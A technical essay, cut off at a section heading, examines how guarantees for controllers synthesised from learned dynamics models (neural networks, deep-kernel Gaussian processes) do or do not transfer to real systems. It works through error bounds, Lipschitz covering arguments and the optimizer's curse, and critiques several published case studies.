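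A controller built from a finite abstraction is a lookup table, so its action can jump at the border between two cells. Two states a millimetre apart across a border can receive opposite actions, so that one run passes the obstacle on the left and the other on the right. The two runs may also enter a labelled region at different steps, which puts their automata in different states, and no finite Lipschitz constant L covers either kind of jump.

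For these controllers, the engineer can include the model error in the synthesis itself, as a disturbance w that may take any value of size up to e:

x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), u(k)) + w(k) + v(k)

If e bounds the model error, every run of the real system is also a run of this disturbed model. A controller that satisfies the formula whatever values w takes will then satisfy it on the real system too. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument for systems without control inputs, and it works the same way for each input.

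On a grid, the program only has to widen each enclosure by e on each side. In the earlier one-neuron example, the predictions from the cell [0, 1] lie in [1.2, 1.9], and the probability of landing in [1, 2] is at least 0.543. With e = 0.1, the enclosure becomes [1.1, 2.0] and the lower bound on the probability falls to 0.477. The drop is moderate for one step, but the adversary can choose the worst error again at every step.

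Replanning from measured states also limits the effect of model error, because each new prediction starts with no gap between the predicted and real states, but it does not make the model more accurate. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares a planner that saw only the first observation with one that observed the result of every action. When both predicted thirty steps ahead, observing every result raised the success rate from 36% to 52% of episodes. With five-step predictions, the rate rose only from 23% to 30%, partly because such short predictions seldom reach the goal.

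### Probabilities

For a system with noise, the engineer has to compare distributions of the next state. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and input, the model's distribution and the real one are at most ε apart. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, show that the probability of satisfying a formula over N steps then differs by at most

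1 − (1 − ε)^N

This is because we can pair each run of the model with a run of the system so that the two agree for as long as possible. If a pair has agreed so far, it also agrees at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The pair therefore agrees for all N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N, and in that case either both runs satisfy the specification or both violate it.

With ε = 0.04 and N = 20, the bound is 0.56, so a proven probability of 0.95 on the model guarantees only 0.39 on the system. The loss can be this large. If a walking robot falls with probability 0.04 at each step and the model omits falls, the probability of staying upright for 20 steps is 1 in the model but 0.96²⁰ = 0.44 in reality.

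A distance of 0.04 means the network is quite accurate. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, this is the distance when their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the car model of Adams and colleagues, the position noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an error of 0.03 in one coordinate is enough to produce this distance. To lose at most 0.05 of probability over 20 steps, the error would have to stay below about 0.002. The limit is stricter when there is less noise. Without noise, any error gives a distance of 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, so an engineer would do better to use scores.

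The bound is also uninformative for tasks without a deadline, because it approaches 1 as N grows. The guarantee of Adams and colleagues does not limit the number of steps, so an engineer would have to add a limit before transferring it in this way. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) derives a separate bound for reaching a goal eventually.

Scores can also be used to bound the difference between the model's and the system's satisfaction probabilities. Renganathan shows that, when both run with the same noise, these probabilities differ by at most the sum of the probability that a run of the model scores within L_μ · η of zero and the probability that the gap between the two runs exceeds a chosen η. Suppose 6% of the model's runs score between −0.2 and 0.2, L_μ is 1, and the gap exceeds 0.2 in 1% of cases. The probabilities then differ by at most 0.07, so a proven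 probability of 0.95 for the model guarantees at least 0.88 for the system. An engineer can estimate the 6% by simulating the model, but the 1% depends on the real system.

### Finite data fit more than one system

Each of these conditions contains a number that describes the real system, such as e, ε or the chance of a large gap. No amount of recorded data can establish that number without further assumptions.

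For any finite set of recorded transitions, any controller, and any starting state not in the records, there is a second system that reproduces every recorded transition exactly but moves from that starting state straight into the obstacle, violating the formula. The change in behaviour can be continuous and confined to a small ball around the starting state that contains no data. The second system fits the data as well as the real one does, so no calculation from the data and the network can determine which of the two produced the recordings.

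A method whose guarantee covers the real system must therefore rule out the second system by assumption. It may assume a limit on how fast the real dynamics can change, so that between closely spaced data points they cannot differ much from the data. Or it may assume that new cases resemble those used to measure the error. Samari and colleagues describe the same difficulty for direct methods, which do not use a network, because finite data cannot capture every behaviour of the system.

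Random sampling does support a weaker conclusion. If an engineer tests 300 random spots on the factory floor and finds none of them slippery, the engineer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the floor is slippery. The robot's path could still cross a slippery spot.

### The controller visits other states than the data

A network's average error depends on the distribution of states over which it is averaged. On the factory floor, a randomly chosen spot is oily with probability 0.01. If the finished controller spends one step in five on the oil, the same network's root-mean-square error along the controller's runs is √(0.2 × 0.3²) = 0.13 m, more than four times the figure for the whole floor, because the robot spends a larger share of its time where the network is wrong.

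Further rounds of data collection reduce this distribution shift but may not remove it, because synthesis on the retrained network can produce a different path. Model error also takes the real system off the predicted path, into states that are in neither the data nor the plan. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* notes that the states within one run depend on each other, which breaks the usual assumption that test cases are independent draws from one distribution.

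### Optimisation selects favourable errors

Even if the controller stayed within well-recorded states, its predicted score would tend to be too high, because synthesis picks the controller that scores best on the model. Suppose an optimiser compares 100 controllers that all score 0 on the real system, and the model's errors add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each predicted score. The highest predicted score will be about 0.25 on average, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the true score. An engineer who required a predicted score at least two standard deviations above zero would usually accept this controller, although its real score is zero.

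Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for its size: with N candidates of similar real quality and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). The rule overestimates for small N. For 100 candidates it gives 3.0σ, while the actual average is 2.5σ. The average grows slowly with N, reaching about 3.8σ for 9,000 candidates.

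The effect is weaker when many candidates share the same error, because a shared error doesn't change which one ranks first. It is also weaker when the candidates differ in real quality by much more than σ, because the choice then mostly reflects real quality.

Synthesis on a grid also involves selection. In each of thousands of cells, the program of Adams and colleagues picks the best of seven actions based on the network's predictions. If the seven were equally good and the prediction errors independent, the chosen action would look better than it is by an average of 1.35 standard deviations of the error. The program's worst-case calculation does not correct for this, because its probability intervals are computed as if the network were exact.

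### A measured case

Jia and colleagues measured this effect on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their planner used DINO-WM, a learned model that predicts image features, to search thousands of action sequences for the one whose predicted outcome was closest to an image of the goal. As in score optimisation, the planner chose its actions by searching through a learned model's predictions, although it used no temporal-logic formula.

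The sequence with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 of 112 tasks when executed. In all 68 failures, the real outcome had a higher cost than the predicted one, by a median factor of 2.3. Part of this excess is expected, since failed runs have bad outcomes by definition. But that doesn't easily explain why the predicted costs also ranked sequences badly. Within a task, the cost of the real outcome ranked successful sequences ahead of failed ones 98% of the time, while the cost of the predicted outcome did so only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. The cost was therefore a good measure of success when applied to real outcomes, but not when the planner applied it to predictions.

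Searching harder did not help. A search four times as large found a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second learned model, successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference that chance could explain. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports one similar case, in which a plan with four optimisation updates solved a block-pushing task, but one with twelve updates had a better predicted score and failed.

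On another block-pushing task, where the models were more accurate, Jia and colleagues found that most failures instead occurred because the search missed a solution that the model would have ranked above the chosen sequence. The larger search raised successes with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 out of 96. They then made only the model worse, by storing its numbers with fewer bits. At full precision, the model ranked a failing sequence above a known solution in 22% of the failures. This share rose to 90% at five bits and 100% at three. Since the task and the planner stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model's errors cause such failures.

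On Metaworld, they also tested a method that didn't use the model. For each of 168 new tasks, they retrieved 30 recorded demonstrations in which the arm's starting and ending positions were similar to the task's. Executing the average of these demonstrations solved 127 tasks, while letting a model choose the best one solved at most 87. Averaging worked this well only because the retrieval used the hand's goal position. When the retrieval used only the starting position, averaging solved 13 tasks.

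### The division-of-labour reply

None of this shows that the theorems about network models are wrong. A defender of such work can reply that its claims were only ever about the model, and that checking the model against reality is a separate job from proving something about it.

Engineers divide the work into verification and validation. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses "verification" for showing that a property holds on a model under stated conditions, and "validation" for checking by experiment that those conditions hold. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that without a model, tests would cover only the cases someone has tried, and that only measurements during operation can show whether a model represents its physical surroundings faithfully. On this view, the argument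 needs both a proof about the model and evidence that the model fits the real system, and it would be unfair to fault the proof for not supplying that evidence.

To combine a proof about the model with tests of the real system, the proof has to state a testable condition under which its guarantee holds for the real system, for example "the controller satisfies the formula if the model error stays below 0.05 in this region". The tests then have to check that condition for this controller at the states it will visit.

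The theorem of Adams and colleagues does not come with such a condition. An engineer could apply it directly to the real system only if the model error were exactly zero and the noise exactly Gaussian with the assumed covariance. If the validation team reports that the model error is at most 0.02, the theorem includes no way to use this number. If the task has a deadline, the engineer can fall back on the total variation bound, but may lose most of the guarantee. Alternatively, the engineer can ask for a new synthesis with every enclosure widened by 0.02. This is a small change to the program, so the gap is easy to repair once there is a trustworthy limit on the error.

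The division of labour also fails when the validation team measures the wrong quantity. On the factory floor, one team could correctly prove that the planned path is safe on the model, and another could correctly report an average error of 0.03 m, yet the robot would still enter the keep-out zone.

A controller can work well without a proof that covers the real system. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) states that reaching the goal in the learned model does not guarantee success on the real system. The planner relies on replanning to correct the model's errors, and it solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems on a real robot. The evidence that it works on the robot comes from those 30 trials and does not depend on any proof about the model.

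### An open problem in 2023, and now

In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), two of whom co-wrote the Adams paper, wrote that the missing part, formally quantifying the learning error of neural network dynamic models, "remains an open problem". Some methods could attach a confidence level to the error, but according to Reed and colleagues, the results of those methods could not be carried through the synthesis procedure.

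They responded by changing the model so that their networks feed into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They include that uncertainty in the transition probabilities of the abstraction. This lets them state a guarantee for the unknown system, under the assumption that the real dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process they chose. They also warn that a poorly trained network can make the model understate its uncertainty.

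Since then, Mathiesen and colleagues have shown how to compute a formal limit on a network's error over a whole region, if the engineer has the real system's equations or linear functions that bound them. Their program divides the region into boxes and, in each box, replaces the real dynamics with a linear approximation and a certified limit on the approximation's error. A network verifier then searches for a point where, given that limit, the network and the real dynamics could differ by more than the allowed amount. If it finds one, the program compares the network with the real equations at that point, and splits the box if the actual difference is within the allowed amount.

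For example, suppose the real dynamics are f(x) = x² on the box [0, 1] and the network outputs x − 0.125. The tangent to f at the centre, x = 0.5, is x − 0.25, and f(x) exceeds it by (x − 0.5)², which is between 0 and 0.25. So f(x) lies between x − 0.25 and x, and the network's error is at most 0.125 everywhere in the box.

Mathiesen and colleagues handle systems with up to seven dimensions. Their method solves the problem when an engineer has trained a network as a simpler substitute for known but complicated equations. If the system is known only through recordings, the bounding functions would have to come from an assumption about how the system behaves between data points.

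Confidence-based limits have also moved closer to controller design. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* uses separate calibration data to set limits on the model error that vary across the state space, and a planner then keeps a matching distance from obstacles. This solves part of the problem that Reed and colleagues described, but the task is to reach a target under fixed constraints, not to satisfy a general temporal-logic formula. An explicit penalty reduces the guarantee to account for the difference between the calibration data and the states that the controller meets. That penalty depends on how much the model differs from the real system at states where nobody has measured the error, so the engineer cannot calculate it from the data.

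## Bounding the model error from a smoothness assumption

The most common assumption about how a system behaves between recorded points is that it has a known Lipschitz constant. With that constant, the model error at the data points gives a limit on the error everywhere in a region. The limit holds with certainty, so a synthesis program can use it directly, but it depends on having the right constant and closely spaced data.

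### The covering bound

Let z stand for a state and input together, and let z′ be the data point nearest to z. The model error at z splits into three differences:

f(z) − f̂(z) = [f(z) − f(z′)] + [f(z′) − f̂(z′)] + [f̂(z′) − f̂(z)]

The middle bracket is the error at a data point, which the engineer can measure. The other two brackets are the changes in the system and in the network between z′ and z. Let L_f and L_f̂ be the Lipschitz constants of the system and the network, and let α be the largest error at any data point. The covering radius δ is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest data point. Then, everywhere in the region,

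‖Δ(z)‖ ≤ α + (L_f + L_f̂) · δ

For example, the slope of the earlier one-neuron network on [0, 1] is at most 0.9. Suppose the real system's constant is 1.1, and the engineer measures an error of at most 0.05 at each of 21 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. Every state is within 0.025 of a data point, so the error is at most 0.05 + (0.9 + 1.1) × 0.025 = 0.1.

Adding the two Lipschitz constants covers the case where the outputs of the system and the network change in opposite directions between data points. A good network's output changes with the system's, so the error usually changes more slowly than the sum allows. An engineer who knows a Lipschitz constant for the error can use it instead of the sum. But that constant also depends on the real system, so it can't be computed from the network alone.

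Noise makes α hard to measure. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a recorded next state typically lies about 0.5 from the prediction even when the network is perfect. The engineer would have to start the system from the same state 2,500 times and average the next states to bring the standard error down to 0.01. In a simulator, the engineer may be able to switch the noise off.

If the assumed constant is too small, the bound can be false. Suppose an engineer tests the factory floor so that every spot is within 0.5 m of a test, but all the tests miss an oil patch 0.8 m across. The model error is zero at every test. If the engineer assumes that the error has a constant of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 m, but the robot drifts 0.3 m on the oil. If the error rises from 0 to 0.3 m over the last centimetre before the oil, its true constant is 30. With that constant, the bound would be 15 m, and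 the engineer could see that the tests are too sparse.

Data can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, if two data points differ by more than it allows, but not that it is large enough, because the system may be steeper between the points. No constant is large enough for a system that jumps, such as a robot that hits a wall.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of variables. With five variables that each range from 0 to 1, keeping the spacing of the 21-point example requires 21⁵ points, or about 4.1 million, and the covering radius still grows from 0.025 to 0.056. Samari and colleagues note that the data must cover a grid, so the system must be started repeatedly from chosen states. They consider such methods suitable mainly for simulators. The advantage of these methods is that, for a system without noise, the guarantee does not include a probability of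 failure.

### The model error as a disturbance

The covering bound gives the number e that a synthesis program needs to treat the model error as a disturbance. In the one-neuron example, widening by the bound of 0.1 lowered the worst-case probability of landing in [1, 2] from 0.543 to 0.477. If the constant 1.1 is right and the noise is as assumed, the lower figure also holds for the real system.

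The limit only has to hold inside the region that the grid covers, because a run that leaves the region counts as a failure. The program can also give each cell its own e, based on the errors at nearby data points, so that a large error at one point doesn't raise e for the whole region.

If e is too large, the adversary can cancel the controller's moves. Suppose a robot can move at most 0.1 m per step and e is also 0.1 m. Without noise, the adversary can cancel every move, so the program can't prove "eventually reach D" from anywhere outside D. An engineer can check for this before running synthesis by comparing the error bound with the distance the input can move the state in one step.

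### A car with five million samples

Zou (2023) applied this approach to a simulated car in *Abstraction-based Control Synthesis of Unknown Systems Using Neural Network Approximations*, a master's research paper from the University of Waterloo. The paper is a useful case because it covers the whole process from data to controller and reports its constants, so readers can check them.

The car's state is its position and heading, and its inputs are speed and steering angle. The car has to avoid four obstacles while it visits three areas in order and then returns to the first without entering the second. Zou drew five million random states and inputs, computed the car's state 0.03 seconds later, and trained a small network for each state variable. On 50,000 test points, the typical error in the x-coordinate was about 0.0003, and the largest error on any known sample was 0.0011.

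For x, the paper combines this largest error with a constant of 10.66 for the car, a constant of 1.58 for the network and a covering radius of 0.0005:

0.0011 + (10.66 + 1.58) × 0.0005 = 0.0072

The paper doesn't show where the radius of 0.0005 comes from, and five million points are too few to cover the region at that radius. The region has five dimensions, three for the state variables and two for the inputs, and a volume of about 2,500. A five-dimensional ball of radius r has a volume of 5.26r⁵, so covering the region with balls of radius 0.0005 takes at least 1.5 × 10¹⁹ points.

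Zou's samples fill a slightly larger region, with a volume of about 5,800, or 0.00116 per sample. A ball with a volume of 0.00116 has a radius of 0.19, so the covering radius is at least that large. Random points leave larger gaps than the best possible arrangement, so the actual radius is probably above 0.3.

The constant for the car, however, is larger than necessary. Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast two solutions of a differential equation can separate, gives 1.07, but the paper multiplies this by 10, the largest value of x. The table shows how these choices affect the bound.

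| Assumptions | Covering radius | Car's constant | Network's constant | Error bound for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.0005 | 10.66 | 1.58 | 0.0072 |
| Smallest radius that the five million samples allow | 0.19 | 10.66 | 1.58 | 2.3 |
| Same radius, tighter constant for the car | 0.19 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| Same radius, network predicts only the change in the state | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
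| Network predicts the change without using position, evenly spaced points | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

With an error of 0.5, synthesis would find no controller. Each of the first two target areas is exactly 1 unit wide in one direction, but an enclosure that starts from a cell 0.1 wide and is widened by 0.5 on each side is about 1.1 wide. It never fits inside the target, so the adversary can always keep the car out.

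The last two rows show that the same amount of data could support a bound as good as the printed one. The car barely moves in 0.03 seconds, so most of the next state is the present state. If the network predicts only the change, the constants that matter are those of the change, about 0.15 for the car. The change also doesn't depend on where the car is. An engineer who knows this can leave out the position, so the points have to cover only three dimensions. The table assumes the network's constant is also 0.15, which the engineer would have to verify.

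Separately, the printed procedure for using the error bound computes an interval for the next state and then wrongly moves both ends inward by the error. It should move them outward, because the real state may lie outside the range the network predicts. The mistake is easy to make because shrinking by the error is correct for a target region.

The effect is large because the abstraction runs the network five times in each 0.15-second step and applies the error each time. Ignoring how the car's motion changes the width, an x-interval 0.1 wide shrinks to about 0.03. With the correct sign, it would grow to about 0.17.

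The procedure also evaluates the network at only two corners of each cell, the one where every variable is smallest and the one where every variable is largest. This misses part of the range if the next state rises with one variable and falls with another. For a car driving at speed 1 in the y-direction, the next x rises with the current x but falls with the heading. In a cell 0.1 wide in each variable, the two corners miss about 0.003 at each end of the range, almost half the stated error.

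These slips show up in the size of the winning set, which contains the cells from which the program finds a controller that always succeeds. The set had 597,066 cells with the car's true equations and 597,853 with the networks and the error bound. An added disturbance gives the adversary more choices, so the set should normally shrink. A slightly larger set does not prove a mistake, because the interval calculation for the true equations has slack of its own. But the comparison takes no extra work when the true equations are available, as they are in most published case studies.

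The simulated run in the paper completes the task, as expected from the networks' accuracy on test points, but the paper does not prove that every run will. Zou also assumes that the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant for the unknown system. The values in the case study, 2.13 for position and 3.76 for heading, are exactly those the car's equations give, but the method is meant for systems whose equations are unknown.

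### Certified error bounds from known equations

If the equations of the real system are available, an engineer can use more than a single Lipschitz constant. Mathiesen and colleagues' program compares the network with tangents to the real dynamics, box by box. Suppose the slope of a function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In a box that extends r to each side of its centre, the tangent at the centre is off by at most r²/2. If the engineer knows only the value at the centre and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the error can reach r. Approximating the function to within 0.01 on an interval of length 2 therefore takes 8 boxes with tangents and 100 without, and the difference multiplies with each added dimension.

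The paper also describes the version without tangents, which needs only a Lipschitz constant and the value of f at the centre of each box. It would therefore work for an unknown system with one noise-free data point per box. This is the covering bound in another form, and it needs just as many points.

Given the system's equations, the method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons on all ten benchmarks. The largest benchmark, a spacecraft with five state variables and two inputs, took 95 seconds on a desktop processor. An earlier method based on dReal, the solver that Zou used to compute the networks' Lipschitz constants, ran for an hour on the same problem without finishing. Two of the benchmarks contain a square root or cube root whose slope is infinite at zero, so they have no Lipschitz constant and the covering bound would not apply to them.

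Another of their tests shows why the largest error matters. They trained a network to predict 50 future states of a two-dimensional system, and its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04. The program then searched for errors above 0.1. It certified 99.03% of the region and found two starting states near a corner that led to such errors. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest keeping the system out of the uncertified part, which an engineer could do in synthesis by marking the uncertified boxes as obstacles.

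The calculation takes much longer when f has no short equation. In one test, f was itself a network with about 4.2 million parameters, trained on a chaotic system with three variables. Certifying that a smaller network matched f to within 0.6 took 89 hours.

### Transition probabilities from noisy samples

Nazeri and colleagues leave out the network, so the calculation doesn't include its largest error or its Lipschitz constant. The method doesn't require knowledge of the noise that affected each recording.

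Each recorded transition starts from a state in some cell. If another state in that cell had been subject to the same noise, the two next states would be at most L times as far apart as the two starting states, where L is the system's Lipschitz constant. The program draws a box around the recorded next state that is large enough to cover the next state from anywhere in the cell. If the whole box lies inside a target cell, every state in the starting cell would have reached the target under that noise. If the box only touches the target cell, some of them might have.

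Counting the boxes gives the probability interval for an IMDP. Suppose that of the boxes for 1,000 transitions from a cell under one input, 600 lie inside the target and 750 touch it. The probability of reaching the target is then roughly between 0.60 and 0.75. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, widens this range to allow for chance. At the paper's strict confidence level, the range becomes about [0.53, 0.81].

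The test system was a car whose state consisted only of its two position coordinates, with noise in its speed and steering angle. The main experiment had 144 cells and 121 inputs and used 200 million recorded transitions. Building the abstraction took 72 minutes, and the probability that all its intervals are correct is at least 0.95. At the same density, a third state variable would raise the number of transitions to about 7 billion.

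Even 200 million transitions gave no useful result until the program divided each cell into smaller parts, each with its own input. This car's equations give L = 1 for the state, so a box that has to allow for every state in a cell is at least as wide as the cell. It therefore never fits inside a target of the same size, and every lower bound is zero. With nine parts per cell, the boxes are smaller and many of them fit.

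The 0.95 doesn't include the chance that the user's upper limit on L is wrong. The paper mentions ways to estimate L from data, but they require further smoothness assumptions.

### Simulation-gap functions

Some engineers have both a simple model in equations and a detailed simulator that is closer to the machine. They can treat the simulator as the real system, so the model error is the gap between the model and the simulator. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a network to output an upper bound on this gap for each state and input. Training keeps the bound as low as possible while pushing it above every measured gap. Adding a covering term extends the bound to points without data.

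In one example, a robot that can drive in any direction has to reach a target and avoid obstacles in a square arena 3 units wide. A controller designed for the equations alone hit an obstacle in the simulator, while one designed for the equations plus the gap reached the target. The covering radius was 0.01 for states and 0.014 for inputs, which required more than 180 million transitions. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

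The trained limit seems to be looser here than a constant one would be. The covering term includes the trained limit's Lipschitz constant, set to 10, which brings the term to about 0.2, so the final limit is at least that large everywhere. But the measured gap in the first coordinate never exceeds 0.11. A constant limit of 0.11 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so only the gap's own change between data points needs to be added, which gives 0.135 everywhere. The robot moves at most 0.3 in each coordinate per step, so the tighter limit would give the controller noticeably more room.

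Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the Lipschitz constants of the gap from the data. The result, which they call a formal guarantee for the entire state space, holds only if the estimates are at least as large as the true constants. Any slope measured between two noise-free points is at most the true constant, so estimating the constant requires extrapolating beyond the steepest slope in the data.

Simulators often include random noise, and a gap measured without it can be too small. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller based on an earlier, noise-free gap function 1,000 times from one starting state. The simulated wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. They then repeated each simulated step 1,000 times, averaged the results and bounded the gap between this average and the equations. The controller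 based on this new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The paper's 95.95% guarantee covers only the expected trajectory. In a narrow corridor, the average of many runs can stay in the middle while individual runs hit the walls on either side. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a guarantee for the actual trajectories to future work.

Some of the printed numbers are also hard to reconcile:

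- The limit on the position error is about 0.11 per step, but the robot moves at most 0.01 in a step. An adversary with that much freedom could hold the robot anywhere, so a sound synthesis would find no controller. The paper omits the details of how the limit entered the synthesis.
- The stated covering radius of 0.017 requires at least 4.9 million states. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions, that makes about 2 × 10¹² simulated steps. The reported collection time of 8.7 hours would mean almost 70 million steps per second.

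The 1,000 collision-free runs are therefore better evidence for the controller than the theorem is, although they all started from the same state.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant as well

In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) try to avoid assuming a known Lipschitz constant. They place a smooth bump at every recorded transition and add up the bumps to estimate the probability density of the next state, given the present state and input. Integrating this density over a cell gives a transition probability. The density's slope gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which determines how fine the grid has to be. The noise can have an unknown distribution and does not have to be additive.

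The method still assumes smoothness, but the assumption now concerns higher derivatives. The true density must have bounded second derivatives and certain bounded third derivatives, and an engineer needs rough limits on them to calculate a number for the error. The method does not cover systems without noise, because they have no such density.

The guarantees are also asymptotic. They leave out terms that vanish as the amount of data grows, so they don't establish how much data is enough for a particular controller. With n samples and d state variables, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)). Halving the error takes 32 times as much data for two state variables and 1,024 times as much for seven.

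Knowing a system's structure can sometimes remove the need for the constant. Samari and colleagues give the example of monotone systems, in which a larger state always leads to a larger next state. Room temperatures often behave this way, since a room that starts warmer is still warmer a minute later under the same heating. If there is no noise, the next states recorded from the lowest and highest corners of a cell bound the next state from every point in the cell. Evaluating only two corners, as Zou's procedure does, would be correct for such a system.

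## Using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty

A Lipschitz constant has to fit the steepest part of a region, so a bound based on it is loose wherever the system changes more slowly. An engineer can instead train a model that outputs a standard deviation with each prediction. Synthesis then allows for large errors where data are sparse and small errors where data are dense. The engineer doesn't have to supply a constant for the real system, but the guarantee depends on whether the standard deviations are right.

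### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between a function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the values and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. This initial distribution is the prior. Conditioning it on recorded transitions gives a prediction and a variance at every state x:

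mean(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

X is the list of recorded states, y holds the recorded next values of one state variable, K contains the covariances between recorded states, and σ² is the noise variance. The engineer fits a separate process for each action and state variable.

Suppose there is one noise-free recording, with the value 1 at x = 0, and s = 1. With ℓ = 1, the prediction at x = 2 is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the recording gives almost no information about that state. If we change only the prior, by setting ℓ = 10, the prediction becomes 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

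The variance formula does not include the recorded values y, so data that contradict the predictions do not increase the stated uncertainty unless the engineer refits the kernel.

### Deep kernel learning

With a squared exponential kernel, two states are similar only if they lie close together, so a Gaussian process needs a great deal of data in high dimensions. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of data points. Deep kernel learning passes each state through a neural network g and applies the kernel to the network's outputs, or features:

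k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

Reed and colleagues train the network on all the recorded transitions to predict the next state, then freeze it and fit the Gaussian process's kernel. The Gaussian process uses only a few hundred of the transitions to make its predictions. In the version that worked best, the Gaussian process for each state variable takes only the network's prediction of that variable as input.

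To build the abstraction, their program bounds the features in each cell with linear functions, much as Adams and colleagues bound their networks. It then solves a few small optimisation problems to find ranges for the mean and the variance. It computes the transition probabilities from a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the model's variance and the noise variance.

In the earlier one-neuron example, the probability of landing in [1, 2] was between 0.543 and 0.683. If the model's own standard deviation ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 over the cell, the interval becomes [0.507, 0.673]. The rest of the synthesis is the same as for any IMDP.

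The printed theorem for these probabilities needs a small correction, because it computes the upper limit from only the smallest and largest variance, and the probability can be highest at a variance in between. Suppose the target is [1, 2], the prediction is 0, and the total standard deviation ranges from 1 to 3. Standard deviations of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.136 and 0.117, but 1.5 gives 0.161. If the upper limit is too low, the adversary can't send as many runs into an obstacle as it should be able to. The effect is small when the variance hardly changes within a cell.

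### The car and the five-dimensional system

Reed and colleagues tested the method on the systems that Adams and colleagues had used, starting from data instead of given networks. For the three-dimensional car, they recorded 10,000 transitions for each of seven actions and used 400 of them per action for predictions. The car had to avoid a stationary vehicle and reach a goal. After two rounds of splitting cells, the results were:

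| Model | Proven at least 0.95 | Proven below 0.95 | Undecided | Time before splitting | Time for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 36.67% | 43.40% | 19.92% | 81 hours | 26 minutes |
| Deep kernel, all network outputs | 38.06% | 39.04% | 22.90% | 8.2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Deep kernel, one network output per variable | 42.65% | 44.08% | 13.27% | 7.2 hours | 17 minutes |

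The percentages are shares of the volume of the state space. Bounding the kernel over the cells took almost all of the plain process's 81 hours. For the best deep kernel, that step took nine minutes because its kernel has a single input. Computing the linear bounds on the network took another seven hours.

The plain process's smaller training set, the 400 transitions per action rather than the network's full 10,000, explains little of the difference in accuracy. Over 100,000 test points for one action, the largest error was 1.85 for the plain process, 0.17 for a deep kernel whose network was also trained on only the 400 transitions, and 0.09 for the full version.

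A larger certified area is an improvement only if the model's uncertainty estimates are right, since a model that underestimates its uncertainty can also certify more. The plain Gaussian process underestimated its uncertainty at its worst point, where the error was 1.85, or 3.5 times its largest uncertainty estimate anywhere. The best deep kernel's largest error was smaller than its largest uncertainty estimate of 0.15.

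For the five-dimensional system, the first abstraction had 21,171 cells and took almost five hours, including synthesis. It certified 17.14% of the space and left 66.98% undecided. After another hour of splitting cells, 44.36% was certified and 39.46% was undecided. Reed and colleagues give no comparison with a plain Gaussian process because it could not scale to this system.

They also ran the controllers on the simulated systems that had produced the data. For the car, all 1,000 runs succeeded from a region where the proven probability of success was at least 0.979. For the five-dimensional system, all 1,000 runs succeeded from a start where that probability was bounded between 0.70 and 1, and none did from a start where it was bounded between 0 and 0.68. These results agree with the bounds, but the five-dimensional bounds are so wide that agreeing with them is weak evidence.

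### What the correctness theorem assumes

The guarantee of Reed and colleagues assumes that the real dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process prior. They point out that a squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well. This is weaker than the assumption, because a function the kernel can approximate well can still be very unlike a typical draw from the prior.

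A deep kernel builds the trained network into the prior, so the assumption is about how the real system relates to that network. If two states have the same features, every function drawn from the prior has the same value at both. For the assumption to hold in the best-performing version, the real next value of each variable must therefore depend only on the network's prediction of that variable.

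Suppose the robot drives north on the factory floor and the oil pushes it 0.3 m east. The network predicts the same eastward position for every spot on a north–south line, so a recording from a dry spot on that line also lowers the estimated uncertainty at the oily spot, however far apart they are. A plain Gaussian process would estimate high uncertainty at the oily spot if the nearest recording were several length scales away.

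The theorem also averages over all the functions that fit the data. Suppose the controller would succeed on every run under 95% of them and fail on every run under the other 5%. The probability of success is then 0.95, but on any one car the controller either always works or never does, so repeating a failed run won't make it succeed.

### When the learned prior is wrong

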